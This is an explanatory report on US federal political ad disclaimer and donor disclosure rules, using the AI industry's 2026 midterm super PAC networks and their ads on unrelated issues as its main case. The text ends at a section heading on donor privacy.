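# Political ad disclosure rules and AI industry ads about other issues

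## What US law makes a political ad reveal

US federal election law places two separate duties on groups that pay for political advertising. One is the *disclaimer*, a statement on the ad saying who paid for it. The other is *donor disclosure*, reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on who gave the group money. Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to administer campaign finance law. *Campaign Finance Law*, a legal overview from the Congressional Research Service (Whitaker, 2023), makes the same distinction. Viewers see the disclaimer with the ad, but they have to look up donor reports on the FEC's website.

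In the campaign for the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors funded committees that ran ads about immigration enforcement, drug prices or loyalty to Donald Trump. Most of the ads never mentioned AI. These were *off-topic ads*, meaning ads about a subject other than the policy their funders are trying to influence. Nobody can recognise an off-topic ad from the footage alone, because the term depends on who paid for the ad and why. An ad about the price of insulin is on topic if a drug manufacturer pays for it to influence drug policy, but off topic if the funder's real concern is AI regulation. Federal law has no such category, and off-topic ads must meet the same requirements as any others.

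### Who may spend, and what they must report

An *independent expenditure* is spending on a message that openly supports or opposes a candidate and that the spender does not coordinate with any campaign. Under the definition in the FEC's *Other filers*, a guide for groups that are not political committees, the message must expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, as "vote for Smith" does. The law does not limit the amount spent.

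An ad that praises a House member's record on the border and asks viewers to phone the member's office usually falls outside that definition. It may still be an *electioneering communication*, a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a candidate shortly before an election without asking for a vote. The window is 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

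A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on ads but may not give to or coordinate with candidates. Super PACs date from two 2010 court rulings. *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed companies and unions to spend their own funds on independent expenditures, and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* removed the limits on contributions to committees that make only independent expenditures. A group becomes a political committee once it has raised or spent more than $1,000 in a calendar year, and it then has ten days to register, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. A super PAC must report the name, address, occupation and employer of everyone who contributes more than $200 in a calendar year.

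A *501(c)(4) group* is a "social welfare" nonprofit, named for a section of the tax code. It can spend on politics and generally does not have to name its donors publicly. Like a super PAC, it can raise unlimited sums but cannot give to federal candidates. The FEC does not typically treat it as a political committee, so it files no regular list of contributors. It reports independent expenditures above $250 for a given election in a calendar year on one FEC form, and electioneering communications above $10,000 in a calendar year on another.

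Court rulings have shaped how many donors those forms reveal. An FEC regulation used to let a nonprofit name only the donors who had given specifically for the independent expenditure it was reporting. A federal court struck down that regulation in 2018 and an appeals court agreed in 2020, so these groups now have to name more of their donors, as Whitaker explains. A group can still leave out donors who gave for its general work, because the court's test, quoted in the FEC's guidance on the ruling, covers contributions "intended to influence elections". For electioneering communications, a group still has to name only people who gave at least $1,000 to further such ads, a limit that an appeals court upheld in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019).

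A nonprofit can also give money to a super PAC. The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as its donor, but the filings don't have to show where the nonprofit got the money.

### The disclaimer

A federal statute, 52 U.S.C. § 30120, and the FEC's regulation under it, 11 CFR 110.11, require certain political ads to carry a disclaimer naming their sponsor. The regulation's current text is in the eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*. A political committee must put a disclaimer on every public ad it pays for. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* confirms that this includes ads that ask for neither votes nor money, so a super PAC's ad about drug prices needs one. Anyone else, including a 501(c)(4) group, must include a disclaimer only on express advocacy, electioneering communications and appeals for contributions. For example, a nonprofit's television ad that praises a candidate's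 stand on immigration four months before the election, without asking for a vote or a donation, needs no disclaimer under this rule.

When no candidate has authorised the ad, the disclaimer must say so and give the payer's full name and either a permanent street address, a telephone number or a website address. It must also state that no candidate's committee authorised the ad. Radio and television ads must include the spoken line "[Payer's name] is responsible for the content of this advertising". On television, a representative of the payer delivers the line, either in a full-screen view or as a voice-over, and a similar written statement appears at the end. The lettering must be at least 4 percent of the picture height, or about 43 lines on a 1,080-line screen, and must stay up for at least four seconds against a contrasting background.

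Paid internet ads have lighter disclaimer rules. The written disclaimer must be readable without clicking, and in a video it must stay on screen for at least four seconds, but nobody has to speak the "responsible for" line. If the full text would fill more than a quarter of a small ad, the payer may use an *adapted disclaimer*, which gives the payer's name or a familiar abbreviation and a symbol or link that leads to the rest in a single action.

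The rule does not require a super PAC to name its donors in the ad or give its reason for spending. Besides the payer's name, the only other name the spoken line must include is that of the payer's "connected organization", typically the company or union behind a PAC. A super PAC might have no connected organization, and the fictional committee in the FEC's sample registration form for super PACs lists "none".

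How much a viewer learns depends heavily on the payer's name. The FEC's guidance uses two invented names that show the range. A viewer could probably tell whose interests are behind an ad from "Court Jesters Union PAC", which appears in a sample disclaimer, but not from "Critical Reason Super PAC", the committee in the sample form. An ad under either name would comply.

Some state laws go further. *Learning from Campaign Finance Information* (Wood, 2021) describes a Montana disclaimer that tells viewers when anonymous sources funded an ad. But state rules do not fill the federal gap. According to the FEC, an ad that concerns only federal candidates and elections, such as the 2026 House and Senate races, does not have to comply with state or local disclaimer laws.

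### The reporting calendar

PACs have to report their ad spending sooner than their donors. Up to and including the 20th day before an election, a PAC whose independent expenditures on a race reach $10,000 must tell the FEC within 48 hours of the ad's appearance, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*. After that day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. On both forms, the PAC lists the firm it paid, the amount, the date, the candidate and whether the ad supports or opposes that candidate, but not its donors. The forms also have a line for the "purpose" of the expenditure, where the PAC gives the type of ad, such as "Television Advertisement" in the FEC's example.

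A PAC's donors appear in its regular reports, which it may file monthly or quarterly in an election year. The choice affects what the public can see before a primary. Quarterly filers must also file a pre-election report if they have unreported spending on that election, according to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*. The FEC's *2026 Monthly reports* lists no pre-primary report for monthly filers.

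| Report | Period or trigger | Due | Donors listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour | $10,000 or more on a race, up to the 20th day before the election | 48 hours after the ad appears | No |
| 24-hour | $1,000 or more on a race, after the 20th day and more than 24 hours before election day | 24 hours after the ad appears | No |
| Monthly | Previous calendar month | 20th of the month | Yes |
| Quarterly | Previous quarter | April 15, July 15, October 15 | Yes |
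| Pre-primary (quarterly filers with unreported spending) | Up to the 20th day before the primary | 12 days before the primary | Yes |
| Pre-general | October 1 to 14 | October 22 | Yes |
| Post-general | October 15 to November 23 | December 3 | Yes |

For example, New York held its primary on June 23, 2026. According to the FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)*, a quarterly filer that was spending on the race had to file a report by June 11 covering the period to June 3. Voters could then look up its donors twelve days before the primary, but the names of anyone who gave from June 4 onwards weren't due until July 15. A monthly filer's last report before the primary was due on June 20, three days before the vote, and covered the period to May 31. Its June donations were due to be reported on July 20.

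For the general election, the two schedules have the same deadlines. The FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)* lists October 14 as the cut-off for the pre-election report and October 22 as its due date. Quarterly filers had to submit one only if they made contributions or expenditures in the period it covered. Donations made after October 14 did not have to be disclosed until December 3, a month after the vote. The rule for candidates is stricter. In the last weeks before an election, a candidate's committee must notify the FEC within 48 hours of receiving any contribution of $1,000 or more. Super PACs do not have to, however large the contribution. A voter in late October could therefore learn within a day or two that a super PAC had bought more ads, but had to wait until December to learn who had just paid for them.

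Enforcement has also been weak. The FEC needs the votes of four of its six commissioners to make rules or pursue violations, but only two were in office in December 2025 (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). In the summer of 2026, the agency still said it would update its guidance after a recent Supreme Court ruling once it regained a quorum. Without a quorum, the law stays in force and the agency's staff keep working, but the FEC cannot act against a committee that leaves off a disclaimer or files late.

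### What a voter has to put together

For these rules to show a voter the AI interest behind an off-topic ad, four things have to happen before that voter casts a ballot:

1. The voter sees or hears the payer's name and takes it in.
2. The voter links that name to the people or companies who fund the payer.
3. The voter links those funders to AI.
4. The voter links AI to a policy on which the candidate, if elected, will vote.

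The disclaimer identifies only the ad's payer, by putting a name on the screen for four seconds. Donor reports can show who funded the payer, but only if the relevant report is already out and lists the original donor. Wood gives the example of a super PAC whose money could be publicly traced only to a limited liability company, with no record of where the company got it.

The law is less helpful for connecting an ad's funders to the AI industry. A donor's entry lists an employer and occupation, which is enough when the employer is a famous AI laboratory. It helps much less when the donor is a venture capitalist with holdings in forty companies, because the entry doesn't include the industry the donor hopes to benefit. No federal filing covers the policy the donors want to influence, so even complete, timely reports would not show whether they cared about state AI laws, chip exports, copyright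 or something unrelated to AI.

An ad about the sponsor's own issue spares the voter most of this work. If a super PAC says that a candidate will stop Washington from strangling American AI, the viewer learns the policy from the ad and can make a fair guess at who is paying, even if the committee's name means nothing to them. If the ad is about border security, the viewer has to rely entirely on the disclosure rules, and some viewers drop out at each step. If, purely for illustration, half of viewers managed each step and only those who managed one could go on to the next, one viewer in sixteen would complete all four.

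Voters are more likely to learn who funded an ad if someone else does the research. A reporter or a rival campaign can search the filings once, identify the donors, explain what they want from Congress and publish the result. A voter who reads that account does not need the FEC's website, or even the disclaimer, as long as the account describes the ad well enough for the voter to recognise it. Reporters still depend on the filing schedule, so a reporter covering a June primary has the same donor reports as anyone else.

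## Who paid for the AI industry's 2026 ads, and what the ads talked about

By election day, reporters and researchers had published what they found in the AI industry's filings. Molly White, a writer who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) both rely on her count. Most of the money came from two rival networks, one opposing strict AI regulation and one favouring it.

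Each network buys ads through one super PAC for Democratic races and another for Republican races. The four are Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. None of these names mentions AI, so a voter who reads one in a disclaimer might not suspect a connection to it.

### The networks and their money

Leading the Future, the network that opposes strict regulation, launched in August 2025. It is a super PAC that mainly passes its money to Think Big, for Democratic races, and American Mission, for Republican ones. Its largest donors are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; his wife, Anna Brockman; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Each of the four gave $12.5 million in the first round, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100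 million campaign*. By the election, Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each and the Brockmans $25 million together, according to Sataua. Other backers include the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir.

Reported totals for the network differ. The large gifts that Sataua lists add up to $75 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, reports $125 million from the same people and Andreessen Horowitz itself. The cash balances fit the lower figure better. Koltai also reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, which would leave $73 million of the larger sum. Yet the whole network held only $34 million in late October, according to an Intercept analysis that Sataua cites. Stan puts its balance at the end of the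 cycle at just over $20 million.

The Public First network started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helps lead it, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs its Republican arm. The network's central group, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs. Its main known donor is Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic has given it $40 million, according to Koltai. The table shows both networks' structures and the transfers that Koltai found in FEC filings.

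| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Central funder | Leading the Future, a super PAC | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group |
| Main known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Anthropic |
| Ads in Democratic races | Think Big: $20M from Leading the Future | Jobs and Democracy PAC: $15.4M from Public First Action, $4M from Public First PAC |
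| Ads in Republican races | American Mission: $20M from Leading the Future | Defending Our Values PAC: $7.9M from Public First Action, $0.3M from Public First PAC |
| Other affiliate | Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group | Public First PAC, a bipartisan super PAC: $1M from Public First Action |

Public First PAC had paid out $4.4 million but received only $1 million from Public First Action, so at least $3.4 million came from other sources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

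Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to Public First Action could not be used on elections, yet the nonprofit gave its three super PACs $24.3 million. Both can be true if the nonprofit has other, unnamed donors. A restricted gift can also free up other money for elections by covering the group's non-election costs. The super PACs' filings name the nonprofit but not its donors, so they don't show whether any of Anthropic's money paid for a given ad.

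OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is different because the Brockmans gave as individuals. Some OpenAI employees reject the idea that the network represents the company. One, who posts under the pseudonym Roon, wrote that Leading the Future and OpenAI's Global Affairs team have "entirely opposite views on certain issues", according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Other AI money came from outside the two networks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has several committees, including Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow and American Technology Excellence Project. Usamah Andrabi listed these in The Nation, as quoted in AlterNet's *Explosive warning issued about who's really pulling Trump's strings*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state-level primaries, including races for the state legislature, which planned to take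 up data centres in 2027. Meta owns data centre campuses in the state. A 501(c)(4) group called Innovation Council Action planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to back, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on election money, published a much larger total than White's in September. Its report, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and nonprofits. That total covers money given, much of which the groups had not spent on candidates for Congress, while White's covers spending on House and Senate races.

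### What each network wants from Congress

The networks disagree most sharply over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Companies lobbying for light regulation had twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. In one attempt, Senator Ted Cruz tried to limit state AI laws through a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress, in a framework it sent to lawmakers, to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". The winners of the November elections would vote on such proposals.

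Leading the Future wants one national standard for AI and argues that state-by-state rules stifle innovation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS that it would back leaders who would establish "a clear, consistent national framework" and help the United States win the race against China. Public First Action wants states to keep their authority over AI. According to The Texas Tribune, the priorities on its website also include legal protection for whistleblowers who "expose dangerous activity by AI companies" and a requirement that companies making advanced AI tell lawmakers and other authorities in advance what they are doing.

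Critics question the motives on both sides. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and congressional candidate whom Leading the Future opposed, called the group's spending a venture capital investment with possible returns in the trillions. Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page of White's tracker, records the suspicion that Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its own business. Both networks want something specific from Congress, so a voter judging their ads would have reason to know what it is.

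Knowing who paid for an ad would not always have told voters where the candidate stood on AI. Defending Our Values PAC, part of the network that wants states to keep their authority over AI, supported Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican. But in a statement to The Texas Tribune, Mealer called for clear, uniform regulations across the country and promised to help turn Trump's AI framework into law, a position close to Leading the Future's.

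### What the ads talked about

In February 2026, NBC News found no reference to AI in the ads the two networks were running in the year's first congressional primaries. The ads covered subjects such as immigration enforcement, Trump and health care, according to its article *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Think Big spent more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, former members of Congress from Illinois seeking to return, and its ads praised them for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. American Mission spent $500,000 each on biographical ads for two Republicans, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Chris Gober in Texas.

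The Public First network also ran an ad about other issues. It spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, keep her seat. Its ad presented her as a progressive who would fight immigration raids and hold Trump accountable. The ad did not mention a proposed data centre, which was one of the main local disputes in the district at the time. Foushee's opponent, Nida Allam, wanted a moratorium on data centres, while Foushee trusted local officials to decide.

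Later reports found much the same pattern. In April, The Texas Tribune reported that most ads by these super PACs made no explicit mention of AI, though many of the candidates discussed it on their own websites. The website of Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat whom Jobs and Democracy PAC supported, had a chatbot in the form of his family's puppy that ran on Anthropic's Claude and offered to explain his AI plans. In June, News Times (2026) quoted two more ads funded by the AI industry. One, for the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, used a line from Trump: "Celeste Maloy will never let you down." The other praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs".

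Koltai's study for Bellingcat, published the day before the election, covers the longest period. It examines more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against candidates, and the clips it reproduces come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of ads that run on Google's services. Koltai concludes that the AI networks' ads often do not mention AI. The study does not cover television ads or the mailers and texts that the networks also paid for, but NBC and The Texas Tribune also looked at television ads and came to a similar conclusion.

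Koltai also found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks each ran ads supporting Trump and ads criticising him, depending on the voters they were aimed at. In Utah, Think Big ran an ad saying that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", meaning Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funds both super PACs. The Public First network ran opposite messages about Trump within a single state, where Defending Our Values PAC supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Allred. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

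The split into party arms made this easy to miss. A viewer who saw both the McAdams and the Gober ads would have read "Think Big" on one and "American Mission" on the other, with nothing to connect them.

Some ads came closer to discussing AI. In the Gober ad, the narrator praised the candidate's support for "American technology investment right here in Texas, so we can defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. An American Mission ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation". Leading the Future uses beating China and protecting innovation as arguments for light regulation, so a viewer who knew about the debate might have guessed the interest behind these ads. A count of ads that mention AI would leave both out, but a looser count of ads that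 make the funders' case would probably include them.

Leading the Future did run at least one ad about AI regulation, an early attack on Bores. By the end of 2025 it had also given $500,000 to Build American AI, a nonprofit that ran a campaign about AI, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. Public First Action has publicly described its work as a fight against "Big Tech". That description points to the technology industry but doesn't reveal that the group's only disclosed donor is Anthropic, a large AI company.

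### The attacks on Alex Bores

New York's 12th Congressional District, in central Manhattan, is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and nearly a dozen Democrats wanted his seat. Bores, one of the leading candidates, had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first state AI safety laws. He had also worked as an engineer at Palantir, which has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants.

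Leading the Future made Bores its first target. CNN's Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the group's first candidate ads were about races in Texas and New York. The first ad against Bores, in late 2025, attacked his support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on it.

The next ad was about immigration. About five months before the primary, Think Big spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad claiming that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* gives the wording and the cost. The attack suited the district, where most of the leading candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE.

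The ad had some basis in fact, since City & State had already reported that Bores worked at Palantir while it held the ICE contract. But Bores denied ever working on that contract and described refusing to include immigration work in a separate Justice Department project. The campaign said that a 2018 patent naming Bores covered software for reading banks' loan records, and that Palantir did not use the software for ICE. Bores also said that he left because of Palantir's work for ICE, though City & State noted that the controversy had begun well before Bores left. The ad's claim went further than the public evidence, because overlapping dates don't show that Bores built anything for ICE.

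Bores's campaign sent letters to the television stations and a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big. The cease-and-desist letter accused the super PAC of "false and defamatory statements" and of buying the airtime so late on a Friday that stations could not pull the ad over the weekend. Josh Vlasto, who works with both Leading the Future and Think Big, accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded full details of his work at Palantir. Vlasto then brought up the AI law, saying that Bores was "pushing legislation that would hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats". His answer, reported in City & State, revealed the network's interest in AI, which viewers could not see from the ad.

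Bores's side made its own charge of hypocrisy, because Lonsdale, who co-founded the company at the centre of the ad, backed Leading the Future. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican arm, and not to Think Big. If so, Lonsdale's money may not have paid for the ad. City & State called this a technical distinction, and it is a weak one, since the two super PACs share a parent, major donors and a purpose. Lonsdale also had a quarrel with Bores unrelated to deportations. According to Common Dreams, he called Bores a "random legislator in New York state" who wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China".

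By late February, Think Big was running another digital ad, in which the narrator said, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE." The line omits the earlier claim that Bores personally built something for the agency, but it is still misleading because he had left Palantir and "Alex Bores' tech company" could suggest that he owned it. The wording changed after the letter, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused the change.

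Jobs and Democracy PAC answered with ads defending Bores. In one, the narrator said that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat", that they "prop up ICE raids on our community", and that they had targeted Bores "because he's the only one who stood up to them before". It was true and relevant that very rich people with a grievance were paying for the attacks. But the lines that NBC quotes don't mention what Bores had stood up to them about, or that the ad's sponsor belonged to a network whose main known donor was an AI company. Viewers could learn little more about AI from the defence than from the attack.

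Spending on both sides rose steeply over the following months.

| Point in the race | Think Big against Bores | Public First network for Bores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | nearly $120,000 | – | City & State |
| January 2026 | about $446,000 | – | City & State |
| February | more than $1.5M | – | NBC News |
| Mid-March | $2.3M | – | Popular Information |
| Mid-April | – | nearly $470,000 | Axios |
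| By June | $5.7M | – | Common Dreams |
| Final total | more than $8.1M | about $15M | Sataua |

The Public First network's total grew about thirtyfold between mid-April and the end of the race. Sledge gives a somewhat lower combined figure for the two networks, $21.3 million, which is still about two-fifths of the $50.7 million Sledge found they had spent on all the primaries. In July, White's tracker showed that the Leading the Future network had spent $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans, so its negative advertising was almost entirely about one state legislator, Bores, who finished second in the race. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

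### The reasons the networks give

Carson gave NBC the most direct explanation, saying that Public First knows "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" because people are worried about the cost of living, corruption and whether the economy works for them. Carson added that the network considers those worries inseparable from AI. If so, its ads could have made the connection. The Foushee race offered an obvious chance, because the candidates disagreed about a data centre, and data centres affect local energy use and the local environment.

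Hunt told NBC that Leading the Future looks for "the most pro-innovation candidates when it comes to AI", using a questionnaire and a review of candidates' statements and records. Hunt called the debate over AI "still in its infancy" and expected the public conversation to mature. This suggests that Hunt, like Carson, thinks most voters are not yet choosing candidates based on AI policy, though Hunt did not give that as the reason for the ads' subjects.

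Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long used the same tactic, campaigning on whatever matters most to the voters in a given race, according to NBC. Leading the Future's closest model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which Vlasto used to advise. Crypto groups spent over $130 million in the 2024 general elections and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to NOTUS.

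Reporters have also suggested that the ads avoid AI because it is unpopular. The Texas Tribune links the absence of AI from the ads to polls in which most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres nearby. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Unpopularity could explain why a group that wants light regulation would avoid the subject. It is a weaker explanation for Public First, whose position is popular. Another Gallup poll found that 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development, and Carson boasted to NOTUS of having 85 percent of public sentiment. Public First still ran ads about other subjects, so low salience better explains its choice. Either reason could explain why Leading the Future avoided AI and why Think Big switched from Bores's AI law to ICE. In his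 statement to City & State, Vlasto defended the new ad without saying why the subject had changed.

Both networks could help elect sympathetic candidates without persuading voters about AI. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the super PACs were spending on candidates who already shared their views: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." An ad about border security or health care serves that strategy as well as one about AI if it wins votes. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Tribune that candidates typically take note of who spends on their behalf, and that other policymakers may also listen to an industry that could spend against them in future. An ad that never mentions AI can therefore make the industry's interest clear to politicians, even if voters learn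 nothing about it.

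## The view that existing disclosure already does its job

By election day, anyone who followed the news closely could have learned who the main known donors to both AI networks were. Reporters took most of this from filings that federal law already requires. Defenders of the present rules see this as disclosure working as intended: a super PAC names its donors, a few people with a reason to look read the reports, and everyone else hears about the donors from them. They add that an ad's claims can be true whoever pays for it, and that making more groups name their donors would do harm.

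### Reporters and opponents read the filings

The New York primary best supports this view. On April 2, nearly twelve weeks before the vote, ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) named the Brockmans as donors to Leading the Future, gave the size of their gifts and reported how much an allied super PAC had spent against Alex Bores. Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) followed on June 17. A voter who remembered a payer's name from an ad could also look it up in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which lists each group's spending on the race beside links to its FEC filings. The same page labels Think Big "pro-innovation" and Jobs and Democracy PAC "pro-safety", which connects each name to a policy position.

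Opponents spread the information too. Bores made AI his main issue and told ABC that a few Trump megadonors who had made billions from AI wanted no regulation of it. In April, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, joined 13 other organisations in urging Democratic members of Congress to disavow the endorsement of Leading the Future, whose backers it described as Trump's biggest supporters in tech.

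David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, said in the ABC article that the AI money was not going on secret spending or bribery, and that the groups were using it to convince voters whom to elect. "This might actually be democracy functioning really well," he said.

Primo's description is too generous to the nonprofits. It fits Leading the Future, a super PAC with named donors, much better. In the same article, a spokesman for Public First Action said the group had raised about $50 million. Anthropic had announced a $20 million gift by then, so as much as $30 million had no publicly named source. Build American AI, the nonprofit on the other side, is no more open. Citation Needed lists its income as "not publicly reported".

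The coverage may not have reached the people who saw the ads. Someone who sees an ad about drug prices during a football game may never read a story about who paid for it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after the primary that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. But Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced voters treated AI as a priority, even though 57 percent of them said in a March NBC News poll that its risks outweighed its benefits. Research by people sceptical of disclosure also weakens the press argument. *Disclosing Disclosure* (Carpenter, Primo and colleagues, 2014) cites two earlier studies that found news reports include donor data less often than people commonly think.

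New York was also an unusual race, with a huge amount of money, a national press corps nearby and a candidate under attack. That candidate had good reason to tell voters who was behind the ads. Candidates have no such reason when the ads praise them, and until July the Leading the Future network's ads outside New York were almost all supportive. A rival with enough money to be heard could still raise the subject. Coverage of the general election could also come late. Koltai's study of the ads appeared on November 2, too late for people who had already voted.

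### What donors' names add to what voters already know

Primo has a second reason for thinking that voters don't need more information than they have. He set it out in *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, a research review that the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of charitable donors, published in March 2024. He calls the idea "information at the margin". One fact about a candidate may matter a lot to a voter who knows nothing else, but each further fact matters less. Candidates already make public statements and collect endorsements, so a donor's name helps only if it tells voters something new and changes their view.

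Primo tested this in a survey experiment, published in 2013, about a ballot measure. One group read only a brief description of the measure. A second group could also read voter guides and news articles, and a third had the same material with donor information added to the articles. Primo then asked everyone where various interest groups stood on the measure. The people with donor information did no better than the second group.

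The review also cites experiments by Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz, who found that people, including well-informed ones, tend to assume that an interest group they don't know shares their own views. If so, learning that an unfamiliar group backs a candidate could lead voters to support someone whose views they don't share.

A 2026 case supports Primo. The Tech Oversight Project asked Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and other members to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. Public First Action told ABC that it had run ads thanking Gottheimer for his record on AI. A voter who knew that one of the networks supported Gottheimer could not have inferred which side he would take on state AI laws.

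But the ballot-measure experiment is a poor guide to an ad from Think Big. Voter guides often list who supports a measure, and the names of the trade associations in such fights reveal their interests. Think Big's name reveals nothing about its interests, so the connection to AI comes from reports of who funds it. Broockman and colleagues' finding arguably supports this distinction, because voters are most likely to project their own views onto a group they cannot place. Primo also grants in the review that knowing which candidate a group supports could be particularly useful in primaries, where party labels do not separate the candidates. The ads for Valerie Foushee and Chris Gober and the attacks on Bores all ran in primaries. Wood adds that voters can learn from the money behind a candidate what type of candidate it is, beyond a place on the left-right scale. Primo's experiment did not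 test that, because it asked about interest groups' positions.

Primo's theory is also hard to reconcile with the argument about the press. If donors' names add almost nothing to what voters know, it hardly matters that reporters publish them. A defender of the current rules can hold both views only by claiming that the present amount of disclosure is useful and any more would be wasted, and the 2013 experiment did not test for such a threshold.

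The review calls campaign finance disclosure "a policy failure", a much broader claim than that donor information adds little in some settings. The review states that Primo kept complete editorial control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Nonprofit World Should Embrace, Not Fear, Congressional Interest in Donor Transparency* describes the Roundtable as conservative. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that litigates against disclosure rules, published an earlier report on the subject by Primo (2011). It also paid for Primo and Milyo's (2024) Supreme Court brief against San Francisco's disclaimer rules, *Brief of Amici Curiae Dr. David Primo and Dr. Jeffrey Milyo*. In 2025, plaintiffs fighting Maine's limits on gifts to super PACs paid Primo $12,000 for an expert report, according to his *Declaration of David M. Primo* (2025). The 2013 experiment appeared in *Election Law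 Journal*, which is peer-reviewed.

### An ad can be true whoever pays for it

Defenders of the rules could answer that voters don't need this list of funders to judge an ad. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argued in Roll Call in 2007 that readers could judge a claim about donor disclosure without knowing who gave money to Cato. The health care votes that Think Big praised in its ads for Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. are on the public record, and they matter to someone who cares about health insurance whether a hospital, a union or an AI investor paid for the ads. Other interest groups also run ads about issues other than their own, so a rule aimed only at AI companies would be hard to justify.

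This works well for claims that viewers can check, but less well for the ad accusing Bores of building technology for ICE, because few viewers could have found out what he did at Palantir. When people can't check a claim, knowing the speaker's motive helps them decide how much to trust it.

Disclosing who paid for an ad also serves a purpose other than helping voters judge its accuracy. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the disclosure of campaign donors partly because it helps voters see which interests a candidate is likely to respond to in office. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, reads that reason narrowly in his guide to *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (Smith 2021). The Institute for Free Speech, which he founded and which opposes most limits on political spending, published the guide. Smith argues that *Buckley* did not endorse disclosure as a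 way to make voters more or less sceptical of an ad's argument. Even on this reading, the AI connection is useful to a voter choosing between Bean and a rival. Bean's vote on health care was real, but it doesn't show whom Bean would listen to on state AI laws.

### Donor privacy from the NAACP to *Bonta*

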